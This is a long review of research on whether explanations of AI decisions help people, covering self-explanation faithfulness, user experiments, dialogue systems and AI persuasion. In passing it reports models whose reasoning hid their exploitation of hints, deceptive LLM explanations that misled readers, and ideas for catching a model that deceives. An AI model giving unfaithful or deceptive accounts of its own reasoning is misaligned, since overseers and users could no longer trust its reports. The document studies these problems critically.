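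These results don't contradict the addition case, because the tests measure different things. Someone who believed that Claude carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, and to any other sum it gets right. The carrying account is faithful to the model's behaviour but not to its computation. The difference would matter to an engineer trying to work out why the model fails on longer sums. For an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would change a refusal, an account that predicts the decision correctly is enough, at least while the model and its applicants stay much the same.

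There is also evidence that training can make self-explanations more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly set weights on the options' features. The researchers therefore knew the right explanation for the models' choices. The models could report the weights fairly accurately without being told them. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for decisions where the researchers had not set the weights.

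Training that rewards only correct answers is less promising. Chen and colleagues found that it made reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When they rewarded models for exploiting hints that pointed to wrong answers, the models learned to do so almost every time, but in most of the experiments their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Developers who want accurate explanations apparently have to train models specifically to give them, which requires cases where the true explanation is known.

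### What a true account leaves open

Even a true explanation might not help the person who receives it. The two processes the model used to add 36 and 59 take a paragraph to describe, though the sum is simple. Even an expert may learn little from an accurate score. A doctor can't tell from a feature's high score whether the model is misusing that feature or, as in the example from Haufe and colleagues, legitimately using it to correct another. None of these tests measures whether a doctor or an applicant would understand a true explanation or do anything better because of it.

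The tests also cannot show that a decision was right, because an explanation can accurately describe a model that decides badly. Before Slack and colleagues added the disguise, their classifier decided by race alone, and LIME correctly attributed its decisions entirely to race.

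## Controlled experiments with explanations given once

To find out whether an explanation helps a doctor or an applicant, researchers have to give it to people and see what they do with it. In the simplest experiments, participants receive a finished explanation, such as a formula or a set of highlighted words, and can't ask questions about it. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, their survey of 100 user studies, that most explanations still work this way.

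Few researchers who work on explanation methods test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability (0.7%) reported a study with human participants. They used keywords to pick out the papers that might involve people, so they probably missed some, but even ten times as many would be only 7%.

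### What an experiment can measure

Suppose the lender shows its loan officers an explanation next to each estimate and wants to know whether this helps. It could test whether officers can predict the model's estimate for the next applicant, or whether they notice when an estimate is wrong, perhaps because the file contains somebody else's missed payment. It could also check whether they make better decisions by counting how many of the borrowers they approve repay.

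Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An officer who follows wrong advice over-relies on the model, and one who rejects correct advice under-relies on it. Finally, the lender could ask the officers whether they found the explanations satisfying and whether they trust the model.

Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. An officer might predict the model perfectly and still not notice its mistakes, or enjoy explanations that don't affect any decision. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers* summarises a review of 107 experimental user studies. The review was meant to clarify how explanations, users' perceptions and real outcomes are connected, because neither researchers nor practitioners had a clear account of this.

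### Advice that people accept

Early experiments mostly measured whether explanations made people accept a system's advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered traces of its steps, justifications, and accounts of its overall strategy, three types of explanation close to those Clancey and Swartout had distinguished in the 1980s. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most.

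This supports Swartout's view that professionals want more than a replay of the program's steps, though 20 people is a small sample. In a later experiment, 146 insolvency professionals used a working expert system on a complex case. According to *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, they were more likely to follow the system's recommendations when they could consult explanations. Less experienced staff used the general explanations offered during data entry more than experts did.

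Accepting advice is desirable only if the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply to other fields, such as auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. But an explanation that makes bad advice more acceptable could do the most harm in those fields, because nobody would find out quickly that it was bad advice.

### Reasons with nothing in them

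People sometimes comply with a request because it comes with a reason, even an empty one. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz described an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. Some requests included no reason, some included a real one (being in a rush), and others included the reason that the person had to make copies, which is true of everyone who wants to use a photocopier.

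| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was larger. People apparently considered the reason once agreeing would inconvenience them.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got "placebic" explanations, which looked like reasons but conveyed no information. People given placebic explanations trusted the system about as much as those given real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed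 a moderate difference. The result still suggests that a developer who measures only trust can't tell whether users have learned anything from an explanation.

The photocopier results also suggest that people are more likely to accept an empty explanation when they have little at stake. A refused applicant has a lot to lose and may read the lender's letter closely, while a loan officer with 50 files to get through may accept an explanation without checking whether it gives a real reason, as people at the photocopier did when the request was small.

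### A model that people can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people understand a model best when they can inspect all of it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple model, which multiplied each feature of a flat by a fixed amount and added up the results.

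The researchers varied only whether the model used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and whether participants saw its formula. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the flats in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the model's presentation. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

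In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. Transparency therefore improved understanding, if understanding a model means being able to predict it. But these participants followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats.

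The last two flats tested whether people could spot a mistake. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000, which few buyers would pay for them in a one-bedroom flat. Participants who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't, even though it showed them the $350,000 figure.

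The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, so unfamiliarity with New York property prices doesn't explain it. In both experiments, some participants had no model. They made better estimates for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms than participants with a model did, and participants who could see the model's formula did worst.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from two further experiments that the formula had probably overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice when a flat was unusual. In one experiment, participants gave their own estimates for all the flats before they learned there was a model. Those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out that the flat had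 an unusual combination of features, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

These results complicate Rudin's argument for readable models. Publishing the formula didn't make people in a hurry better at supervising the model, though an auditor with an afternoon to study the formula might well notice how it treats bathrooms.

### Teams of people and AI

Several experiments from around 2020 seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, participants working alone correctly recognised 51.1% of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI recognised 87%, and the two together recognised 74.6%. The explanations might have helped only by persuading people to defer to the more accurate AI, which would have done better still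 on its own.

Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could catch some of the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. For the review tasks, they fixed the AI's accuracy at 84% by choosing which 50 examples to include.

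Participants in the comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either highlighted words that LIME had scored as influential or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked out. For the exam questions, it was a short written argument. Some participants saw an explanation for the AI's answer only, and some also saw one for its second choice. In an "adaptive" version, the second explanation appeared only when the AI was unsure.

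People working with the AI did better than either did alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't add to the benefit. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, people who saw the AI's confidence 89%, and people who also saw highlights for its answer 88%. Neither the adaptive version nor the explanations written by a person made a significant difference.

Explanations did change behaviour, though. Participants who saw the case for the AI's answer did better when it was right and, on the beer reviews and exam questions, worse when it was wrong. The invented figures below show how these effects can cancel out when the AI is right about 42 reviews out of 50:

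| | Follows right advice (42 reviews) | Follows wrong advice (8 reviews) | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence only | 95% | 45% | 44.3 |
| Confidence and explanation | 97% | 55% | 44.3 |

The explanation raises over-reliance by 10 percentage points and reduces under-reliance by 2. Overall accuracy stays the same because the model's advice is right much more often than it is wrong. A lender that tracked only overall accuracy would see no problem, but it would refuse more of the applicants whom the model had wrongly rejected.

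The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of its mistakes on these reviews obvious and may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

Participants' opinions didn't match their results. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A company that judged the explanations by surveying its users would probably have kept them.

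Better explanations may not solve the problem, since the researchers had already tried to provide high-quality ones by having a person write them. For the exam questions, the writer produced a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong. Readers can't use such an argument to tell when the AI is mistaken, because it would sound much the same if the AI were right. The arguments also weren't faithful to the AI, since they came from the writer and not from anything the AI had computed.

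### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare tasks with different scoring, researchers often express each result as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g\approx\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of the two groups and $s$ is the typical spread of scores among participants. There is also a small correction for experiments with few people.

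The most direct evidence on explanations comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which covers 33 studies in which people chose between set options. People who received an AI's advice with an explanation did considerably better than people with no help, but this difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. They did only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation.

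Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked more broadly at how well people perform with AI. They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 results draw on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

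| Comparison | Source | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanation, against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanation, against advice only | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
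| People with generative AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with generative AI, against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small. In the beer task, where participants' accuracy typically varied by about 5 percentage points, it would amount to less than half a point. Even this may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting, found larger benefits. The effect was 0.28 in the studies Haag rated as high-risk and 0.05 in those rated as low-risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer clearly above zero.

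Haag also found no significant difference between giving people feature scores, counterfactuals or similar examples. One possible reason is that each format suits some tasks and not others, so its successes and failures average out. The theory Haag draws on predicts this, but few of the experiments checked how well the explanation fitted the task.

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues had different findings on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, experiments with explanations had no better results than experiments without them, and the researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to the topic. In the 2026 analysis, people's gain from using generative AI, compared with working alone, was larger when the AI gave an explanation ($p=0.002$).

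The newer result is weaker evidence than its $p$-value suggests. It comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models, easier tasks or more motivated participants. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they warn that these comparisons don't establish causes. Haag's second comparison is better suited to the question because it is between explained and unexplained advice. However, Haag's studies cover older kinds of explanation, so a language model's explanations could be more useful.

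People's ability to tell when to trust themselves seems to matter more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, explanations may be least useful to people who are bad at the task, even though they need the most help.

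Explanations have a clearer connection with trust. Across 90 studies, people tended to trust more explainable systems more, although the correlation was only moderate. Greater trust benefits a company that wants people to use its product, but it benefits the people the system makes decisions about only if the system deserves that trust.

### Explanations that language models write

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, people who received long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without checking their facts or logic.

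In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is encouraging because it means that people read explanations and notice some faults. But a model that explained its mistakes more coherently would remove one of the signs people use to catch them.

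Explanations can be even more harmful when someone designs them to mislead. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people judged whether news headlines were true, with feedback from an AI system. The system labelled headlines true or false and sometimes explained the label. When the label was wrong, a deceptive explanation strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than the label alone did. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. They were less persuasive when the argument was logically invalid, because participants found such arguments less credible.

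A company that judged explanations by how persuasive they were might therefore choose the deceptive ones. However, the participants had little information beyond the headline, the explanation and what they already knew. A reader with time to look the story up would be harder to fool.

One response is to give explanations only when they are likely to help. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will stop people from dismissing good advice without making them accept much more bad advice. A sceptical user may also read the explanation more critically. The system would have to keep estimating how much the user trusts it, so it would no longer give everyone the same finished text.

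### What weak effects mean

These experiments support the Paderborn group's objection that information alone may not enable people to understand or act. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people complete and perfectly faithful information about a model, which helped them predict the model's output but did not improve their decisions.

However, the results don't show that a conversation would have worked better, because none of these participants had one. Some of the evidence even counts against that idea. A single note about an unusual flat was one-way, like any other written explanation, yet it removed most of the harm the formula had done. It helped because it told people something they needed to know and had overlooked. A conversation could provide the same information, but it could also give a persuasive system more chances to defend a wrong answer.

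The experiments also differ greatly from a case such as a refused loan. Participants took about 17 seconds over each beer or book review and could lose only a small payment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy ($2.50 in the first two experiments). Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one for beating the AI, so lack of effort is a less convincing explanation of their results. But a bonus of a few dollars is very different from being responsible for a patient's treatment. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people doing paid online tasks gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals would gain.

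These limits could also hide harms. A professional who uses the same system every day might learn where it fails, or might stop reading its explanations after the first week. A 15-minute experiment can't show which happens.

Most importantly, the participants were usually making decisions rather than being subject to them. Accuracy is a sensible measure for a loan officer, but the applicant may want to correct a file, challenge a rule or find out what to do next. An explanation that doesn't make the officer more accurate could still show the applicant that a missed payment on their file was someone else's. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to give people a decision they had reason to dispute and test whether the explanation helped them dispute it.

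## Studies of explanation in dialogue

A loan applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment could clear up the error quickly in conversation. The loan officer would mention the payment, the applicant would deny it, and the officer would check again. Participants in the one-way experiments couldn't reply. To find out what being able to reply contributes, other researchers have recorded people explaining things to each other and built programs that answer questions.

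### What happens when nobody can answer

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had 76 students work in pairs with Lego. A "director" looked at a finished model of six to eight blocks and told a "builder" how to copy it. Each pair made ten models. In 28 pairs the partners talked live, and for half of these a low barrier stopped the director from seeing the builder's blocks. In the other ten pairs, the director recorded the instructions, and the builder worked from the tape later and could pause and rewind it.

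The Paderborn group's figure of eight times as many errors comes from comparing the tapes with live talk across the barrier. Builders got 39% of the models wrong when working from the tapes and 5% when they could speak to the director. Removing the barrier roughly halved the time taken but hardly improved accuracy (five wrong models out of 140, compared with seven). Whether the partners could see each other's faces made no measurable difference. These results are mildly encouraging for text-only systems, since being able to ask questions seems to have prevented most of the mistakes.

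The tapes were probably at fault. The builder with the worst tape got all ten models wrong, and a second builder with the same tape got nine wrong. The directors apparently left things out or described them badly, and nobody could ask them what they meant. The experimenter also gave live directors an advantage by showing them any mistakes after each model, while those who recorded tapes never learned how their instructions had turned out. A recording of unrehearsed speech is also not much like a letter. Clark and Krych point out that professional writers get no immediate response either, but learn to revise their work so that readers understand it. A lender could likewise test its letters on a few applicants and revise them.

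The letter-writer's own opinion may not be a reliable guide to whether the reader understood. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), people said ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one particular meaning. They overestimated how often their listeners understood. People who overheard them and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate this.

### How explainers and explainees divide the work

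The Lego experiment shows that replies matter, but it covers only instructions for a small physical task. To study explanation more broadly, researchers have collected and labelled conversations in which people explain ideas.

*Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) analyses conversations from a video series by the magazine *Wired*. In each episode an expert explains one topic, such as black holes or machine learning, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. Five freelance annotators labelled all 1,550 turns in 65 of these conversations, recording what each turn was about and what the speaker was doing in it.

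The experts adjusted to their partners. With children, 8.4% of turns dealt with a related topic instead of the main one, compared with 30.9% with colleagues. Statements that simply gave information made up 34.0% of turns with children and 52.9% with colleagues. Questions that checked what the other person knew or had understood took up a larger share of the conversation with children.

Explainees gave explanations of their own in 35.5% of their turns and feedback in another 29.5%, but they signalled that they hadn't understood in only 16 of 760 turns. Perhaps they nearly always understood, or perhaps they didn't like to admit confusion on camera. Either way, the experts can't have relied much on explainees saying they were confused, and a program couldn't either. The experts also asked about explainees' prior knowledge roughly twice as often as they checked whether an explanation had worked.

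These were edited videos made for an audience, and nobody tested what the explainees had learned. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) adds conversations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers took only exchanges of at least six turns from the most-discussed threads, so their collection leaves out people who were satisfied, or gave up, after one answer.

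In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) wanted rules that a program could follow. They labelled 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. From these they derived a protocol that specifies which moves can follow which. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The explainee can then accept the explanation, ask for more, or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the explanation can resume when the argument ends.

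The most useful part is the move for arguing with an explanation. People often argued with explanations in the spoken human conversations but hardly ever in the chatbot transcripts. Without this move, a lender's program might treat "that payment wasn't mine" as a request to hear more about the payment.

To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play a computer version of a railway board game with help from an assistant that predicted the opponent's plans, partly from where the opponent was looking. A hidden person wrote the assistant's messages, following the protocol. In one exchange, a player rejected a prediction and named a different city, and the assistant agreed and gave a new prediction. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The other five broke it by combining moves, for example when a player asked a question and started an argument before getting an answer.

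The result of 96 out of 101 is weaker confirmation than it seems, because one of the two partners had instructions to follow the protocol. It shows that people can talk to a system that works this way, but the researchers did not test whether the players understood the assistant better as a result. An older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes a stage where the explainer checks the explainee's understanding, but Madumal and colleagues left it out because they didn't find it in their data. People mostly let an explanation stand once the other person had acknowledged it, so a program that copied them would also fail to check whether the explanation had been understood.

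### When a remark counts as an explanation

To label turns, someone has to decide which are explanations. Conversation analysts are wary of making that decision from outside. They study recordings in fine detail to see how the participants treat each remark, and the best evidence is usually what the other person does next. If a loan officer says "you missed a payment" and the applicant answers "oh, that's why", the two of them have treated the remark as an explanation. If the applicant answers "are you calling me a liar?", the applicant has taken it as an accusation.

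Albert, Buschmeier and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to XAI in *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?* They follow the Paderborn group in holding that an explanation needs continuing contributions from both parties, however accurate its technical content. According to a notice from the research institute Horizon (*What counts as explanation in social interaction?*), the paper examines everyday encounters with several technologies and does not aim at a general measure of explainability.

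By studying recordings closely, researchers can tell that a person took something as an explanation, but not whether the explanation was true of the model, so they still need to check separately for faithfulness.

*Can AI explain AI?* (Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues, 2024) examines whether conversational AI can help users make sense of a system they can't see into. Its participants interacted with two AI systems that the researchers had built. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) reports one finding from this approach that bears on the design of language models. Its explainer, which ran on GPT-4, showed some signs of building an explanation jointly, but only when participants actively drew it into doing so. This means that participants who most needed help with asking would have received the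 least.

### The same explanations in a dashboard and a chat

The social view implies that people should get more from a set of explanations if they can ask for them in conversation. An early system, TalkToModel (2023), let users question a model in ordinary language. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that most participants preferred TalkToModel to the alternative and performed better with it. The paper's own experiment had less favourable results, and is especially relevant here because the task was to approve or refuse loans.

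The 306 participants each judged ten applications. They first decided alone, then saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time, after which they could change their decision. One group got no explanations. The other four could use the same five kinds, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out altered applications. Of these four groups, the first used a dashboard with a tab for each kind, and the second used a chat with buttons and menus. The third used the same chat, but it steered them towards the features they had named as important when deciding alone. The fourth, which the researchers added after registering their plans, could type any question to a chat run by GPT-4, which chose a suitable method and put the result into words.

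| | Correct decisions | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Steered chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant, and following the AI every time would have beaten every group's average. The fourth column is more worrying. When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer more than half the time. Those with the GPT-4 chat did so in about one case in nine, significantly less often than those with the dashboard. The chat group also spent almost three times as long on the study as people who saw no explanations.

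He and colleagues write in their summary that the chat can improve understanding of the AI, but their planned test of this found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the others on what the researchers call objective understanding. This measure compares the three features that participants said had most influenced their own decision with the features SHAP ranked highest. An officer who understood perfectly that the model relied on income, but thought it should not, would get a low score.

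The evidence of over-reliance doesn't depend on that measure. He and colleagues suggest that participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of knowing how something works in more detail than one does. Consistent with this, participants who reported more understanding and more trust tended to over-rely on the AI. But the researchers inferred the illusion without testing for it directly. A direct test could have asked participants to write out how the model worked and then rate their understanding again.

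### Telling a language model to check understanding

The loan chats consisted mostly of answers to questions, with no graded help and no checks on whether users had understood, so the Paderborn group could object that they were conversations in form only. Fichtel and colleagues tested something closer to the theory. Most of them work with the research centre TRR 318, whose current second phase focuses on context.

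Participants chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, to learn about the board game *Quarto!*, black holes or the sleep cycle. For some participants, the model was instructed only to act as an explainer. For others, it was given definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and instructed to use both. Afterwards, everyone took tests of comprehension and enabledness. The results below are averages for the 277 people in the analysis.

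| | Basic instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| How co-constructive the model seemed (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Own rating of comprehension afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension test | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness test | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. With the fuller instructions, the model asked more questions about what people knew, and people wrote more messages and did more explaining themselves. They noticed the change and rated it highly, but on average they scored no better in the tests.

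With the fuller instructions, more people did very well on the comprehension test but more also did badly, which the average scores may not show. The approach could suit some learners and put off others. People who explained more during the chat also tended to score higher, possibly because explaining helps people learn, as earlier research suggests, or because those who had already understood had more to say.

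A more basic problem is that the model wasn't good at scaffolding. In the 14 conversations where people signalled that they were lost, Fichtel and colleagues compared the difficulty of the model's sentences before and after the signal. A readability index fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, as it should have, but for *Quarto!* it rose by 38%. So the experiment shows that telling this model to co-construct didn't help the average learner, but not that co-construction itself fails. Current models are much more capable than Llama 3.1 and might follow the same instructions better.

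Other work from the centre is more hopeful. Fichtel and colleagues cite a 2023 study led by Amelie Robrecht as evidence that more adaptive dialogues make explanations more successful. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues at Bielefeld expect systems that adapt through dialogue to be better. The loan experiment is a reason not to assume this. One difficulty is knowing what to adapt. Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues analysed explanations between people in *Adding Why to What?* (2023), and note that these vary so much that their common features are hard to find.

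### Agentic interpretability

In these experiments, the language model explained something other than itself, such as a loan model or the sleep cycle. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand the model itself. They call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative in a conversation of several turns and forms a picture of what the user knows in order to help the user understand it better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the model's internals without its participation.

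Their favourite comparison is with a teacher. Suppose a chess program plays better than any human and uses ideas that people have no words for. An agentic version would work out what a particular player already understands, perhaps sacrifices but not slow positional play, then set puzzles just beyond that level and answer the player's questions. Researchers have already taught grandmasters new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, but not through this kind of conversation.

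Kim and colleagues also propose a way to check whether such teaching has worked. Let $x$ be an input to the model, $y$ its output, and $f(x,y)$ some property the person is trying to learn about, such as whether the model would rate $y$ as a good answer. After the conversation, the person sees new examples and predicts the property. Their prediction $\hat{c}$ is right if

$$\hat{c}=f(x,y)$$

Someone who learns in conversation that the model rates flowery language more highly should then predict its ratings more accurately. This test does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether the conversation was helpful. A lender could also use it, by asking an applicant who has talked to the program to predict which of ten other people the model would refuse.

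Kim and colleagues accept that language models often don't know why they behave as they do, which is a difficulty for the proposal. They hope the person and the model can find out together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and the model answering them. This could reveal patterns in the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't expose a false explanation that predicts the right answers, such as Claude's story that it adds by carrying the 1.

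Kim and colleagues also propose "open-model surgery", which might expose this mismatch. Researchers would talk to a model while altering its internal workings, as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. An engineer could switch off the process that works out the last digit and ask the model to explain its new answers. If it went on describing the school method while its last digits came out wrong, its explanation would clearly not match its calculation. Kim and colleagues think the method could also expose a model that was trying to deceive people, since it would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it didn't control.

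They concede, however, that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and recommend inspective methods where the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive. They also answer the complaint that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine by suggesting that the model could write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. Such a report would be useful to a refused applicant, but it would repeat any mistake the model had made in the conversation.

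So far, all of this is only a research plan. Experiments will be hard to repeat because the human's replies are part of the method and vary between conversations. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development. This would be quick and cheap, but a model might follow explanations that would baffle a person.

### Persuasion and the feeling of having learned

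A model that infers what someone knows could also use that information to change their mind. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader by text, and then rated their agreement again.

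The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to raise money for a charity that the fundraisers' firm had worked for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

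Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's advantage in the opinion experiments to how much it wrote. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

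Participants felt they had learned less from the slower AI, but their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers didn't randomly assign people to true or false claims, so these are only associations. Even so, a company that asks users after a chat whether they learned something can't conclude much from a yes.

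These systems were instructed to persuade, and a lender's explainer presumably wouldn't be. The loan experiment suggests that this offers limited protection, since people abandoned correct answers even though the GPT-4 chat wasn't told to win them over. The effects on opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for a decision made on the day, such as whether to appeal against a refusal before the deadline.

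It may help if the system asks more questions and makes fewer assertions. Fichtel and colleagues mention an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI turned its explanations into questions. People were better at judging whether an argument was logical when the AI asked these questions than when it told them the answer.

### Separating the conversation from its content

People who feel well informed after a conversation may have understood more or only become more confident, so researchers have to measure both to tell the difference. In Fichtel and colleagues' results for *Quarto!*, people who used the model with fuller instructions rated their comprehension significantly higher than the others did (4.0 against 3.8), but their comprehension scores were almost the same (73.9% and 73.3%). Judged by the ratings alone, the fuller instructions would have seemed to improve comprehension,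 though a significant difference in one topic out of three could be chance.

He and colleagues also measured both, though the reservation about their test of understanding still applies. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned but didn't test what they knew. Clark and Krych have the cleanest measure, because a Lego model either matches the original or doesn't, but they didn't ask the builders how sure they were.

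It is harder to show that the interaction itself made the difference, because people who talk to an explainer usually also receive different information, and more of it. Lego builders instructed live heard better instructions than those with tapes, and the two versions of Llama wrote different texts. Slowing the persuasive AI down removed two thirds of its claims. The loan experiment comes closest to keeping the content fixed, since the dashboard and the chats drew on the same five methods. But users chose which explanations to open, GPT-4 reworded the results, and people using the chats spent longer on the task.

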